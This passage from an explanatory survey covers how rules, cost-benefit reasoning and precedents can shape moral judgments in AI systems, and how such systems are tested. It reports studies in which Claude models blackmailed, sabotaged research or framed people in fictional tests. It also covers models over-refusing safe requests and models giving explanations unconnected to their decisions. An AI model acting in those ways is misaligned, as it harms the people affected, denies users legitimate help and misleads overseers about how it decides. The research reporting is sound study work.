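Feedback can also reward the wrong thing. *A computational theory of learning moral weights* presents a simulation of agents that learn how much weight to give each person's welfare. Some learn in markets, where cooperating with strangers is rewarded, and others in environments where exploiting people is rewarded. People also learn to care more about distant others if they attend to how their past actions affected those others, according to *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), UC Irvine's summary of a talk by Falk Lieder, one of the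 researchers behind the ferry experiments. A program that records only effects on its own users cannot learn to care about distant others in this way.

An agent that keeps promises because training rewarded it for doing so may behave well without being moral in any deeper sense. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) use recent philosophical work on norms to seek clearer criteria for when such an agent's behavior counts as moral.

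Rules and calculation may also both contribute to a single decision. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* reports that many people, when they can, choose a compromise that partly satisfies both conflicting values. A controller that assigns each decision to either rules or calculation can't produce these compromises. It would need a further step that combines the two, or a third method.

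### Rules as cheap substitutes for an agreement

Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, propose such a third method and derive the other two from it. In their theory, the ideal moral judgment is the one everyone affected would agree to after rational bargaining. People rarely have the time and information that real bargaining takes, so they use shortcuts that usually come close to the same result. A shortcut is "resource-rational" when the effort it saves justifies the accuracy it loses.

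Agreement differs from adding up benefits. In an example from Levine and colleagues, two people must divide 10 tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all 10 to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would never agree to it. A standard prediction for rational bargainers is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximizes the product of their gains:

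$$\max_{x}\; x \cdot 2(10 - x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 5$$

Each person gets five tokens. The total is only $15, but both are better off than without a deal.

People can take a shortcut in the process by imagining how a negotiation would go instead of holding one. They can also simplify the terms by agreeing to a standard that covers many future cases, such as a ban on a type of act or a rule for weighing people's welfare. Rules and cost-benefit reasoning are then both approximations of what everyone would have agreed to, and when a rule gives a bad answer, a person can go back and ask what that agreement would have been.

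This suggests that a program should stop following the rule and think further when the chance that thinking will change the answer, multiplied by the gain from a better answer, is larger than what is lost by taking the time to think. If a dispatcher has a 1 in 100 chance of discovering that the rule is wrong, and 900 lives depend on it, the expected gain is 9 lives. A few minutes of delay would normally lose fewer lives than that.

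People don't always behave this way. The stakes in the convoy story are extremely high, yet most of Ritov and Baron's participants kept to the rule. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), a commentary on the theory, likewise argues that computing capacity alone doesn't determine which process people use. Thinking harder doesn't reliably lead to calculation either. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments in which people who reflected on their reasons became more sensitive to moral norms, but more sensitive to consequences in only one.

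Bargaining also raises a moral problem because it favors people with better alternatives. Suppose two people are dividing $10, and the first would still get $4 from someone else if the talks failed. The Nash solution gives the first person $7 and the second $3, because the second has more to lose. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that some people have little or no bargaining power and that many of us still think they have basic rights. A hospital program that simulated bargains between patients would have to give them equal standing first, and bargaining theory doesn't explain why it should.

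### Storing an agreement or a precedent

In the theory, judging by precedent is another shortcut, because generalizing from an old case avoids a new negotiation. One question in published commentaries is what a mind or a program would store. One candidate is an ordinary computer program, such as "Anna may stay up if her parents promised, unless she is ill". This is precise, but it fails on cases its writer didn't think of, and it works only if there is a definite answer to whether she is ill.

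Another candidate is a *probabilistic program*, which can leave a term like "ill" uncertain. If Anna's temperature is slightly raised, the childminding robot would estimate the chance that her parents would count this as illness, say 60%, and act on that estimate or ask them. In Horty's reason model, a factor is either present or absent, so the robot would have to decide whether Anna is ill. The probabilistic version handles vague cases better, but a ruling no longer strictly binds the robot, which could depart from a precedent because an estimate moved from 49% to 51%.

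The robot first has to recognize that a rule applies. The commentaries suggest some cues that people may use to do this. People expect rules in public places, among strangers, and wherever a misunderstanding would have serious consequences, as on roads. Among friends and family, they expect others to consider what each person wants. Researchers have not yet tested how well these cues predict when people look for a rule.

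### Exceptions as the hard test

In routine cases, rules, calculation and imagined agreement mostly give the same answer. Exceptions separate them. Imagine six people waiting at a counter, where each order takes five minutes. Three more people ask to go straight to the front:

| Request | Flat rule against cutting in | Adding up costs and benefits | What everyone would agree to |
|---|---|---|---|
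| A plastic spoon, which takes ten seconds | Refuse | Allow: saves 30 minutes, costs the others one minute in total | Allow: anyone might need a spoon another day |
| A full order, from a banker whose time is worth ten times as much | Refuse | Allow: her half hour outweighs theirs | Refuse, unless she offers them something |
| Five minutes to correct an order that the staff got wrong | Refuse | A tie: saves 30 minutes, costs 30 | Allow: it could happen to anyone |

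The pattern of answers across all three requests shows which method a person or a program used. The agreement column also depends on what people are agreeing to. The six people waiting gain from a standing arrangement that lets anyone fetch a spoon, but not from letting this particular customer do so.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, studied when people accept exceptions to rules. Their motivation was that constraints are a promising way to keep an AI system's behavior acceptable, but may be too inflexible when people would accept an exception. Big Think's *Thinking fast and slow about ethics*, which uses cutting in line as its main example, reports that people's willingness to bend a rule depends partly on the kind of reasoning they use. If so, developers who want a program to learn a single fixed list of permitted exceptions from these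 judgments must also choose which kind of reasoning it should copy.

MoralExceptQA, a dataset from 2022, tests language models on questions like these and compares their answers with people's. Scores from that year describe models that developers have since replaced, so they are a poor guide to current ones. Overall scores can also mislead, even for current models. If people would keep the rule in 70 of 100 cases, a model that never allows an exception gets 70% right without showing any understanding of exceptions. It is more useful to measure separately how often the model refuses a justified exception and how often it allows an unjustified one.

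### A program that people can argue with

If a dispatch system can never redirect a convoy, 900 more people will die when the report about the second camp is accurate. A system that is allowed to override the rule can save them, but it can also act on a false report.

Societies face the same problem, and *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain why people capable of flexible judgment still adopt categorical rules. People often have good reasons for failing to cooperate, but others may find it hard to tell a good reason from an excuse. On this account, rigid rules are a way to manage this ambiguity, trading some efficiency for robustness.

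Suppose a program receives 1,000 requests to break a rule, and 50 of them are justified. If it recognizes 90% of the justified requests and wrongly accepts 5% of the others, it makes 45 good exceptions and about 48 bad ones. Counting the 5 justified requests it refuses, it makes about 53 errors, while a program that never made exceptions would make 50. The flexible program is still better if refusing a justified request leads to a death and granting an unjustified one wastes a few minutes, but it is much worse if those consequences are reversed.

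That calculation assumes that people don't change their requests to suit the program. Someone who is refused can retell the story with different details. If each telling has a 5% chance of success and the chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 tellings will succeed. A program that decides by the size of the benefit is especially easy to exploit. The repaired version of MoralDM, with *k* fixed at 0.95, would divert the convoy once the second camp held more than 2,000 people, so anyone who wanted the food could get it by reporting 2,001 people there.

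A rigid rule resists this because no story changes the answer once the rule applies. But people can still argue that the rule doesn't apply, for example by describing the diversion as a choice of whom to feed instead of an act that kills.

The choice between the two designs should therefore depend on where the facts come from. If the dispatch system can confirm the size of the second camp from sources with nothing to gain, an override carries much less risk. If its only evidence is the word of the person asking, it should keep to the rule and pass the request to someone who can check. Builders can also decide on likely exceptions before anyone asks for one and write them into the rule. For example, the agency might decide that two independent reports are enough to redirect a convoy. The system would then be following its rule when it sent trucks to the second camp, and a single caller's story,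 however moving, would not be enough to redirect them.

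## Using language models to judge by cases and rules

A dispatch system that waits for two independent reports has to recognize a report when it arrives as an email or a phone call. The programs described so far can't do that, so someone had to rewrite the convoy story in simplified English for MoralDM, score each refusal of treatment for MedEthEx, and list the factors for the childminding robot. A language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text, accepts the convoy story as Ritov and Baron wrote it and returns a verdict with reasons.

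This saves most of the labor but hides how the cases were matched. MoralDM's modeler can print the logic for the convoy and find the statement that the order *causes* 100 deaths. She can also check which parts of the factory story the program paired with which parts of the convoy. A language model's verdict also depends on whether it treats the diversion as killing or as choosing whom to feed, but nobody can look up that distinction because it is spread across the model's weights. The model may write "this resembles the dam" even if it reached its verdict in some other way.

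Some researchers accept this and train a model on as many judgments as they can collect. Others keep the cases outside the model, where people can read and change them.

### Delphi and 1.7 million judgments

Delphi, from 2021, is an early example of a model trained on collected judgments, and it answers moral questions about any area of everyday life. According to *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023), its makers took a language model that had already learned to answer common-sense questions and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, about 1.7 million items compiled from existing datasets. For one of those datasets, crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb for everyday situations and judged actions in them. Another contains short stories, each with a norm, an intention, an action and its consequences.

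Delphi therefore learned from both rules and cases, but a user can't retrieve either from the trained model. If Delphi gives a bad answer, nobody can find and delete the item responsible, as they could with a bad precedent in MoralDM's library.

Takeshita and colleagues object that a model trained only on common opinion is conservative and can't correct that opinion when it is wrong. They add that such a model is hard to grade because people disagree about dilemmas and political questions. Delphi's makers accept part of this criticism, since they too think people's intuitions and principles from moral theory must influence each other.

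Takeshita and colleagues instead train three models, on data meant to represent utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and combine their scores. They divide each model's scores by the standard deviation of those scores, so that a model with a wide scale can't dominate, and choose the action with the largest sum. In their experiment they calculate the standard deviation over only the options under comparison. With two options, this turns the sum into a vote. If a model scores the options *x* and *y*, the standard deviation is half the gap between them, so the gap after division is always

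$$\frac{|x-y|}{\tfrac{1}{2}|x-y|} = 2$$

A model that slightly prefers one option then counts as much as one that strongly prefers it. Since the three theories have equal weight, the majority wins. MoralDM's formula for *k* had a similar fault. Calculating the standard deviation over a large, fixed set of actions would avoid the problem, but Takeshita and colleagues had difficulty choosing a representative set.

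They also acknowledge a weakness in their utilitarian data. Crowdworkers rated only the well-being of the person described in each sentence, while utilitarianism counts everyone affected. Training on such ratings does little to teach a model that 1,000 refugees matter more than 100.

### Letting the precedents vote

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, keep the decided cases in a database and ask the language model only whether an old case applies to the new one. Their method has three steps:

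1. **Retrieval.** An embedding model converts each case into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system retrieves the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. **Selection.** The language model (a version of GPT-4 Turbo) receives the new case, one retrieved case and the decision in that case. It answers "relevant" or "not relevant". The system repeats this for all 15 cases, and the model keeps no memory of its earlier answers.
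3. **Judgment.** The system adopts the most common decision among the relevant cases. In a tie, the decision in the closest case wins.

Suppose the system has to decide whether to remove a comment from a forum, and the language model marks five old comments as relevant. Moderators removed three of those and kept two, so the system removes the new one. The language model doesn't judge whether the new comment should be removed. Someone who objects can read the five comments and argue that two of the removals don't apply. Without those two, the system would keep the new comment.

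This reveals part of the matching that a language model normally hides. A reader can see which cases counted, but not why, because Chen and Zhang left out written arguments to save labor. The vote also differs from Horty's reason model, where a single precedent can settle a new case, because two precedents that fit loosely can outvote one that fits exactly.

If the model marks none of the retrieved cases as relevant, the system still adopts the decision in the closest one, so it always gives an answer. That may be acceptable for choosing which comments to delete, but a hospital would do better to send such cases to a person.

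The wording of the selection prompt also matters. Chen and Zhang define a precedent as a case with substantially similar circumstances that support a similar decision. But under the prompt, a past decision is relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities" to the old one. A model that followed the prompt literally would accept one of Waldmann and Dieterich's two bomb stories as a precedent for the other. A builder who wants structural matches should request them explicitly, for example by asking whether the acts in both cases move the same thing, either the threat or the victim.

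### Precedents against written guidelines

Chen and Zhang compared their method with having the language model decide from written guidelines. They also ran both procedures with people in place of the model. For three Reddit communities, the aim was to match the moderators' decisions to keep or remove comments. For two groups of social media users, it was to match each group's average rating of a post's toxicity on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the precedents added.

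| Group whose decisions were the standard | Gain for people | Gain for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Users who had seen toxic posts but never been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Users who had also been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

The exception, r/AmItheAsshole, is the community closest to moral judgment, because its members discuss who behaved badly in personal conflicts. But the task was still to predict whether a comment would stay up, not who was in the wrong. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents helped less there because the moderators tolerate ambiguous comments.

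The samples are small. The human results for r/Coronavirus come from a single batch of 10 comments, and those for r/Games from 20.

The comparison also favors precedents in a way that has little to do with reasoning from cases. Both groups of toxicity raters had the same written guidelines, but each group's precedents included that group's own ratings, so the precedents contained information about the group that the guidelines lacked. A fairer comparison would use guidelines written after studying the same ratings, with a line such as "these users rate a mild insult as 3".

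Accuracy leveled off at about 3 retrieved cases for one toxicity group and about 5 for r/Coronavirus, but was still improving at 10 for r/Games. With only one or three cases, accuracy was erratic because one unsuitable case could decide the result.

After selecting precedents, each human participant also gave a personal verdict, which didn't have to follow them. In the four groups where the vote beat the guidelines, these personal verdicts did not differ significantly in accuracy from verdicts based on guidelines. In r/AmItheAsshole, however, the personal verdicts beat the guidelines by 20 points. So for most groups, reading relevant cases did little to improve accuracy unless the cases also determined the verdict.

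Chen and Zhang did not test this with the language model because they couldn't fit all the precedents into one prompt. A chatbot that retrieves a few cases and then writes its own answer works this way, so the gains in the table are not evidence for that design.

### Making up the neighboring cases

Online forums produce many decided cases, but most fields don't. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to build a library of cases from a few examples, and illustrates it with people asking an AI system for legal advice.

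They began with 33 seed cases, many of them from a Reddit forum on legal problems. In one, the owner of a mobile game company sells user data, runs ads and wants to know what the company's legal strategy should cover. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of reply would be appropriate:

- a warning that the question violates the content policy
- a refusal that refers the user to a professional
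- general advice without specific facts
- a detailed answer that cites specific laws
- a question asking for more information

The experts also named the features that affected their choice. For the game company, these included whether children play the games, whether the company operates in states with privacy laws, and whether the advertisers collect data too.

GPT-4 then rewrote each seed case, changing one feature at a time. In different versions of the game company's question, the advertisers collect no data, collect data but keep it to themselves, or share it with the company. Finally, crowdworkers rate all five replies to each version on how appropriate they are, how likely they are to harm the worker, and how likely they are to harm others who ask the same question. Workers can also edit a case that makes no sense.

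Waldmann and Dieterich varied their stories in a similar way. If people accept a detailed answer when the advertisers collect nothing but want a referral when the advertisers share data, comparing the two cases shows that sharing matters. The method could also supply cases missing from GenEth's training, such as the one with the pedestrian, but the language model varies only the features that somebody has named.

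But the generated cases need checking. In the versions that Feng and colleagues print, GPT-4 changed more than the advertisers' behavior. A "popular" company became "successful" in one version and "prominent" in another, and the closing question changed too. If people judged two versions differently, they might be responding to the change in the question rather than the change in the advertisers' behavior.

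Feng and colleagues also point out that some cases make poor precedents because they leave out a key detail or because people have no firm view about them. They were still looking for a way to measure whether a library has enough judgments. Because the library is separate from any model, a builder can replace the model and keep the cases.

### Why rules need cases and cases need rules

The experts in those workshops provided a view of which features matter, which the cases could not provide. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that this is a general problem with cases, and that written rules have the opposite problem.

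If a developer tells a model to be "just", the model's interpretation of the word depends on patterns in its training data, which may vary with language and period. A second rule explaining the first doesn't solve the problem, because it also consists of general words that need interpreting, a point Caputo takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A decided case helps because it provides an application of the word that people have accepted.

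Past cases, on the other hand, don't determine how to decide a new one. As Sunstein argued, any two cases have endless similarities and differences. Suppose a library of cases contains a ruling that a website must restrict what a 12-year-old can see, and the next user is 30. The two users differ in age, but also in name, home town and the time of day they logged on. Without a principle such as "children need more protection than adults", a model would need examples of almost every combination of these features to learn reliably which difference matters.

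Caputo therefore suggests building the rules and cases together. Members of the public would choose principles, a language model would generate cases that test them, and the public would decide those cases and give reasons. The system would also need principles for settling conflicts between the others. Caputo takes an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that political decisions should mainly respect majority opinion, but less so when serious constitutional rights are involved.

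When people who start from different principles choose the same outcome, they have what Sunstein calls an *incompletely theorized agreement*. Caputo hopes a model could use these agreements as fixed points, so people wouldn't have to settle their deeper disagreements first.

Such an agreement is a weaker precedent than it looks. Suppose Anna's mother lets her stay up because of a promise, and her father agrees because there is no school tomorrow. The next time there is a promise on a school night, their reasons lead to opposite answers. A robot that stored only "Anna may stay up" could not detect this. The robot should also store each parent's reason, and ask the parents again when those reasons support different answers.

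Caputo also criticizes Feng and colleagues for letting experts choose the features, because this excludes everyone else's views. He would instead generate the cases from principles chosen by the public. But the lawyers knew that a game company's duties depend on which states it operates in, and a member of the public might never think to ask about that. A builder could let both experts and the public propose features, then test whether changing each one changes people's judgments.

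The essay offers arguments, not results, and Caputo calls for experiments to find out which combination works.

### Experiments with rules, cases and both

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares long written rules with short rules plus illustrative cases. To show how rules might fail, it describes an instructor who wants students to attack a simple website he hosts for the class. A model with a rule against helping with any cyberattack would refuse, although the exercise is harmless.

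In the prompting experiment, the models received either detailed rules covering twelve categories of harm, or cases with brief instructions, such as to reflect on social norms and the law. In the training experiment, Jin and colleagues used each kind of text to generate 500 worked answers and trained a model on them. The table shows how much harmful information the models gave in reply to harmful requests, so lower scores are better.

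| Model | No added rules or cases | Long rules | Short rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, prompted | 0.64 | 2.28 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, prompted | 1.20 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Deepthought-8B, prompted | 7.02 | 1.20 | 0.24 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, trained | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Deepthought-8B, trained | 7.02 | 2.12 | 0.32 |

Short rules with cases did better in every row. Putting the long rules in the prompt also made all three models less helpful with safe requests. Jin and colleagues suggest that the rules made the models give too much weight to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company. Training on short rules and cases reduced helpfulness less. The share of safe requests that LLaMA-3-8B answered fell from 88.0% to 85.2%.

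However, the design changed two things at once, since the version with cases also had much shorter rules. No version had only the short rules or only the cases, so the results can't show whether the cases helped or the long rules hurt performance. Most of the scores are also close to zero, which leaves little room for differences. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long rules better.

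In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied what a training case should contain. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The table shows how often it did such things after different kinds of training.

| Added training | Rate of misconduct |
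|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar situations in which it behaves well and discusses its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advice to *users* who face a dilemma, with 1/28 as much text as in the row above | About 1% |

Thousands of correct decisions had little effect on their own, but adding reasons had a large effect, which fits McLaren's results with SIROCCO. The result in the last row is the most surprising, because in those examples the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice.

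Anthropic's constitution, the company's account of how Claude should think and behave, also shaped that advice. Claude drafted each reply, then rewrote it using the relevant section of the constitution. This method is close to the combination that Caputo proposes, with a model in place of the public, because the principles determined what the examples taught. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate of misconduct rose to 19%. But rewriting may also have improved the replies for reasons unrelated to the constitution.

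In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Because the stories are also cases, the experiment did not test principles alone.

Training on cases that resemble the test can also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues report an impression that teaching principles and examples together works best, but they tested their own company's models, mostly with their own measures.

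Evidence from outside Anthropic is more mixed. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) taught some models with a description of a risk-averse character and others with up to 1,000 worked answers in the same format as the main test. They were teaching attitudes to risk instead of moral judgments. They wanted the models to take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100, but to prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5.

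The difference appeared when the questions changed form, for example by replacing "70%" with "likely" or asking the model to act through a software tool. On two Qwen models, the best versions trained on a description made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, while the versions trained on worked answers did so 46% to 57% of the time. When a question did not list options, models trained on worked answers often replied in their old format and staked everything on the gamble, which suggests they had learned surface features of the cases.

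On two Gemma models, however, worked answers did as well as descriptions or better. The Qwen comparison also favors descriptions, because it uses the best of twelve versions. Adding two or four worked examples to the description usually made the results worse, which counts against a general rule that models need both.

Training examples and explanatory documents may both improve a model's choices without either changing the other's effect. Suppose a model makes the desired choice 10% of the time without training, 20% after training on examples, and 30% after reading documents that explain the value behind them. If both together produce 40%, their separate gains of 10 and 20 percentage points have added up. If they produce 70%, the documents have also changed what the model learned from the examples, as expected if Caputo's argument is correct.

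*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tests for this extra effect in six models. The researchers first trained the models on documents that linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to America, then on examples that favored cream cheese. If the models use the documents to interpret the examples, those trained on the affordability documents should come to favor cheap things in general, and those trained on the America documents should come to favor American things. The researchers found strong evidence that the documents had an effect by themselves, but only weak evidence of an extra effect from combining them with the examples, and the results varied a lot between models. The claim that rules and cases need each other therefore still has more support from argument than from experiment, at least for training.

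### The companies' behavior documents

Companies that build language models face the same choice when they write down how a model should behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec. Jin and colleagues based their long rules partly on the 2024 version and divided them into objectives, rules, defaults and style guidelines. This separates firm limits from ordinary behavior that can change with the situation, much as a hard constraint rules out some options and leaves the rest open.

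Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Caputo complains that its principles all had the same rank, so the model had no guidance when two conflicted. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues show that by 2026 Anthropic was also turning the constitution into cases. Claude generated dilemmas from each section, and the finished answers to them became training data, so the text of the constitution was only part of what shaped the model.

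In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) measured how often principles conflict. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one principle against another. A request about the patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic would be a simple example.

Researchers found thousands of requests for which the written principles contradicted each other or allowed more than one interpretation. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI favored different values in these conflicts. The companies may have since fixed some of the contradictions, but no document of general principles can rank its principles in advance for every situation. A company could treat each conflict as an undecided case, decide it, and publish the decision and the reason next to the principles. Later conflicts with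 the same features would have a precedent, and the public could object to a specific decision instead of a word like "harm".

### Whether a cited precedent did any work

A published ruling constrains a model only if it affects what the model does. Chen and Zhang's method guarantees this in one respect, because the selected precedents determine the decision by vote. But the prompt for selecting precedents includes the decision made in each past case. A model that would remove a comment without any precedents could mark past removals as relevant and leave out the comments that stayed up, so the vote would produce the same decision the model would have made anyway.

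A builder can check for this by reversing the stored decisions and running the selection again. If the model selects cases by their facts, it should choose the same ones, and the final decision should flip. If it chooses different cases and reaches the same final decision as before, the precedents had no influence. Chen and Zhang did not run this check. Leaving the stored decisions out of the selection prompt would prevent the model from selecting cases by their decisions.

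The link between citation and decision is even weaker when a model writes its own reasoning. Jin and colleagues then trained models by reinforcement learning on 500 harmful requests. A model lost a point if it complied, got zero if it refused without explanation, and gained a point if it refused after any reasoning at all. They considered using a second model to grade the reasoning, but decided against it because explanations that came with a correct refusal were usually sensible.

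The trained models gave fewer harmful answers and answered slightly more safe requests than before (89.1% against 88.0% for LLaMA-3-8B). But training rewarded the models for giving an explanation whether or not they based their decisions on it, so a model that cited the same irrelevant case before every refusal would have earned the maximum reward.

The results from Anthropic have a similar limit. The ethical reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues credit is the explanation the model writes for the user, not its internal processing. They also found that a trained model described its beliefs differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think. At least one description must be an unreliable guide to how the model decides.

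*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that the principles it reports fit its responses. The training can change the reports, the responses or both, and it improved the fit even for principles not used in training. A closer fit would help users predict the model's next answer. But it doesn't prove that the principle produced the response, since the model could also pick a principle to suit an answer it has already reached.

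Changing the precedent gives more direct evidence of whether a model uses it. A builder could show a model the convoy story together with the dam story and the ruling "keep the dam shut", then repeat the request with the ruling "open the dam". If the model cites the dam story and leaves the trucks on course both times, the ruling did not affect its answer. If its answer changes, the ruling matters, but the model may just be copying the most recent verdict. To test for copying, the builder could replace the dam story with an unrelated one that has the same ruling. A model that reasons from the precedent should stop following it once the resemblance is gone.

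## Testing a recognition-based model

Swapping one ruling for another shows whether a model uses its precedents, but not whether its answers are any good. A test of the answers has five steps:

1. Choose the standard that the answers have to meet.
2. Work out what a very simple program would score by that standard.
3. Test on cases that played no part in building the model.
4. Change the wording of each case and check that the answer holds.
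5. Change the structure of each case and check that the answer moves as people's answers do.

MoralDM's publications give enough detail to try every step on that program.

### Choosing the standard

People disagree about the convoy, so the tester has to decide what counts as right before running anything.

| Standard | Right answer to the convoy story |
|---|---|
| Majority | Stay on course, because 63% of participants chose that |
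| Spread of views | A 63% chance of staying on course |
| Experts | Whatever ethicists choose, or the considerations they expect an answer to cover |
| Coherence | Either answer, if it fits the model's principles and its other answers |

MoralDM's tests used the majority's answer to each dilemma as the standard. Blass and Forbus did the same. They accept that solutions to moral dilemmas are subjective, but point out that overall trends emerge within a culture or group.

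The majority standard doesn't measure how large the majority is. A program that always leaves the trucks on course matches the majority, but its rate of 100% is 37 percentage points away from people's 63%, while a coin toss is only 13 points away. Over many stories the coin would do badly, because it gives 50% whether people are split or nearly unanimous. A harder test is to predict *who* refuses, for example by giving the model information about which participants hold life as a protected value.

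Experts can grade both verdicts and the reasons given for them, but the tester should hide whether a human or an AI wrote them. *A moral Turing test* reports that people agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who actually wrote them.

In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues propose a standard based on coherence. They want a computational version of *reflective equilibrium*, in which people revise their principles and judgments until the two fit. In one of their examples, a program that allocates donated kidneys gives priority to patients in better general health. This may put low-income patients at a disadvantage, because they are more likely to have other illnesses. A survey about individual patients could easily miss this pattern, which only appears across many decisions. Coherence isn't enough, however, because a program that always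 chose the option with the most deaths would also be coherent.

The spread of views is suitable evidence for testing a model meant to explain how people decide, but testing a program that will direct real convoys also requires the other kinds of evidence.

### Comparing the score with a one-line program

MoralDM answered 8 of 8 stories correctly in its first test. Suppose its true success rate on stories of this kind is *p*, so that the chance of eight correct answers in a row is *p*⁸. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the rate at which this chance drops to 2.5%:

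$$p^8 = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.63$$

A program that fails on 37% of such stories would still get all eight right one time in 40. The same method gives an interval of about 62% to nearly 100% for MoralDM's score of 11 out of 12. A program would need a perfect score on about 35 stories to raise the lower end to 90%.

Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because they treat the stories as a random sample. The MoralDM researchers chose stories in which most participants had preferred the smaller total.

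Blass and Forbus left out their other dilemmas because the right answer was always "do nothing". If those dilemmas include Ritov and Baron's 12 stories, a program that gives this answer without reading the stories would get all 12 right, while MoralDM got 11.

The table gives the same comparison for four of MoralDM's tests. The last row uses the altered stories about the wrestler, the boy soldier and the farmer, except the version on which Iranians split evenly.

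| Test | MoralDM | 95% interval | A one-line rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of stories | 8 of 8 | 63% to 100% | "Pick the smaller total": 8 of 8 |
| Ritov and Baron's stories | 11 of 12 | 62% to nearly 100% | "Do nothing": 12 of 12, if Blass and Forbus's remark covers them |
| Iranian survey | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% | "Pick the larger total": 4 of 4 |
| Altered Iranian stories | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | "Choose the sacrifice": 6 of 10 |

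MoralDM doesn't do better than the one-line rule in any row. But none of these rules works everywhere; "do nothing," for example, would get none of the survey answers right. The modeler also changed MoralDM between rows, first by adding the sacrifice rule and then by adding the Iranian stories. A fair test would fix both the program and the simple rule in advance, then run them on every story.

The same caution applies to comparisons between MoralDM's parts. On the 12 stories, the whole program got three more right than the rule module alone. If the precedents were as likely to spoil an answer as to correct one, three changes would all go the same way 25% of the time (2 × ½³), so the result is only weak evidence that precedents help.

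### Keeping the test cases unseen

Dehghani picked the analogy module's similarity threshold from six values using four of his test stories, which biases his test score upward. If six settings each gave independent random answers to four yes-or-no stories, there would be a 32% chance that at least one got all four right. MoralDM's settings weren't independent guesses, so this figure doesn't apply to it directly.

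A tester with only 12 stories may not want to give up four of them. The tester could instead choose the threshold using 11 stories, test it on the twelfth, and repeat this for each story. Publishing a graph like the one in Dehghani's dissertation, which plots the analogy module's performance as the threshold varies, also helps. A flat curve would mean that the choice of threshold hardly mattered.

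Rules also need to be tested on answers their author hadn't seen when writing them. Dehghani wrote the sacrifice rule after seeing the Iranian answers, so only a new survey with different stories could test it.

Language models make this step harder because they may have been trained on the published dilemmas and on articles reporting how people answered them. *MoReBench* (2025), a collection of 1,000 moral scenarios for testing language models, keeps half of them private. A tester with fewer resources could write new stories with the same structure as a published dilemma. For example, the convoy could become a shipment of blood on its way to one of two hospitals, and the numbers could be changed.

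### Changing the wording

Some changes to a question shouldn't affect a moral answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that language models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgments of these models cannot be upheld.

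*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Sonnet exactly the questions that human participants had received, which makes the comparison direct. But if a model favors whichever option comes first, that bias can look like a moral preference, so the researchers ran supplementary checks. A safer design uses the original wording for the comparison and several reworded versions to measure how much the answers vary.

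Facts about the people in a story can also be surface details. Xu, Zhu and Yan varied protected attributes, such as race or sex, in four kinds of dilemma. They ran 50,400 trials on nine language models and found significant biases in all of them. The equivalent test for a case-based program is to change the victim's nationality and see whether the program retrieves a different precedent.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates several wording effects in recent models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each of the 20 dilemmas is a choice between an action that cost-benefit reasoning favors and one that follows a moral rule. Huang asked models whether they approved of an action and, in separate trials, whether they opposed it. Half the questions listed "yes" first, and the other half "no".

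If a model's answers to the two questions fit together, its pull towards "yes" is 0. A model that always answered "no" would score −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its extended thinking turned off, scored −0.91 when "yes" came first. Huang's results imply a score of −0.49 when "no" came first. The average of the two is the effect of the word, and half the difference is the effect of its position:

$$
\begin{aligned}
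\text{word:} \quad & \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.91 - 0.49) = -0.70 \\
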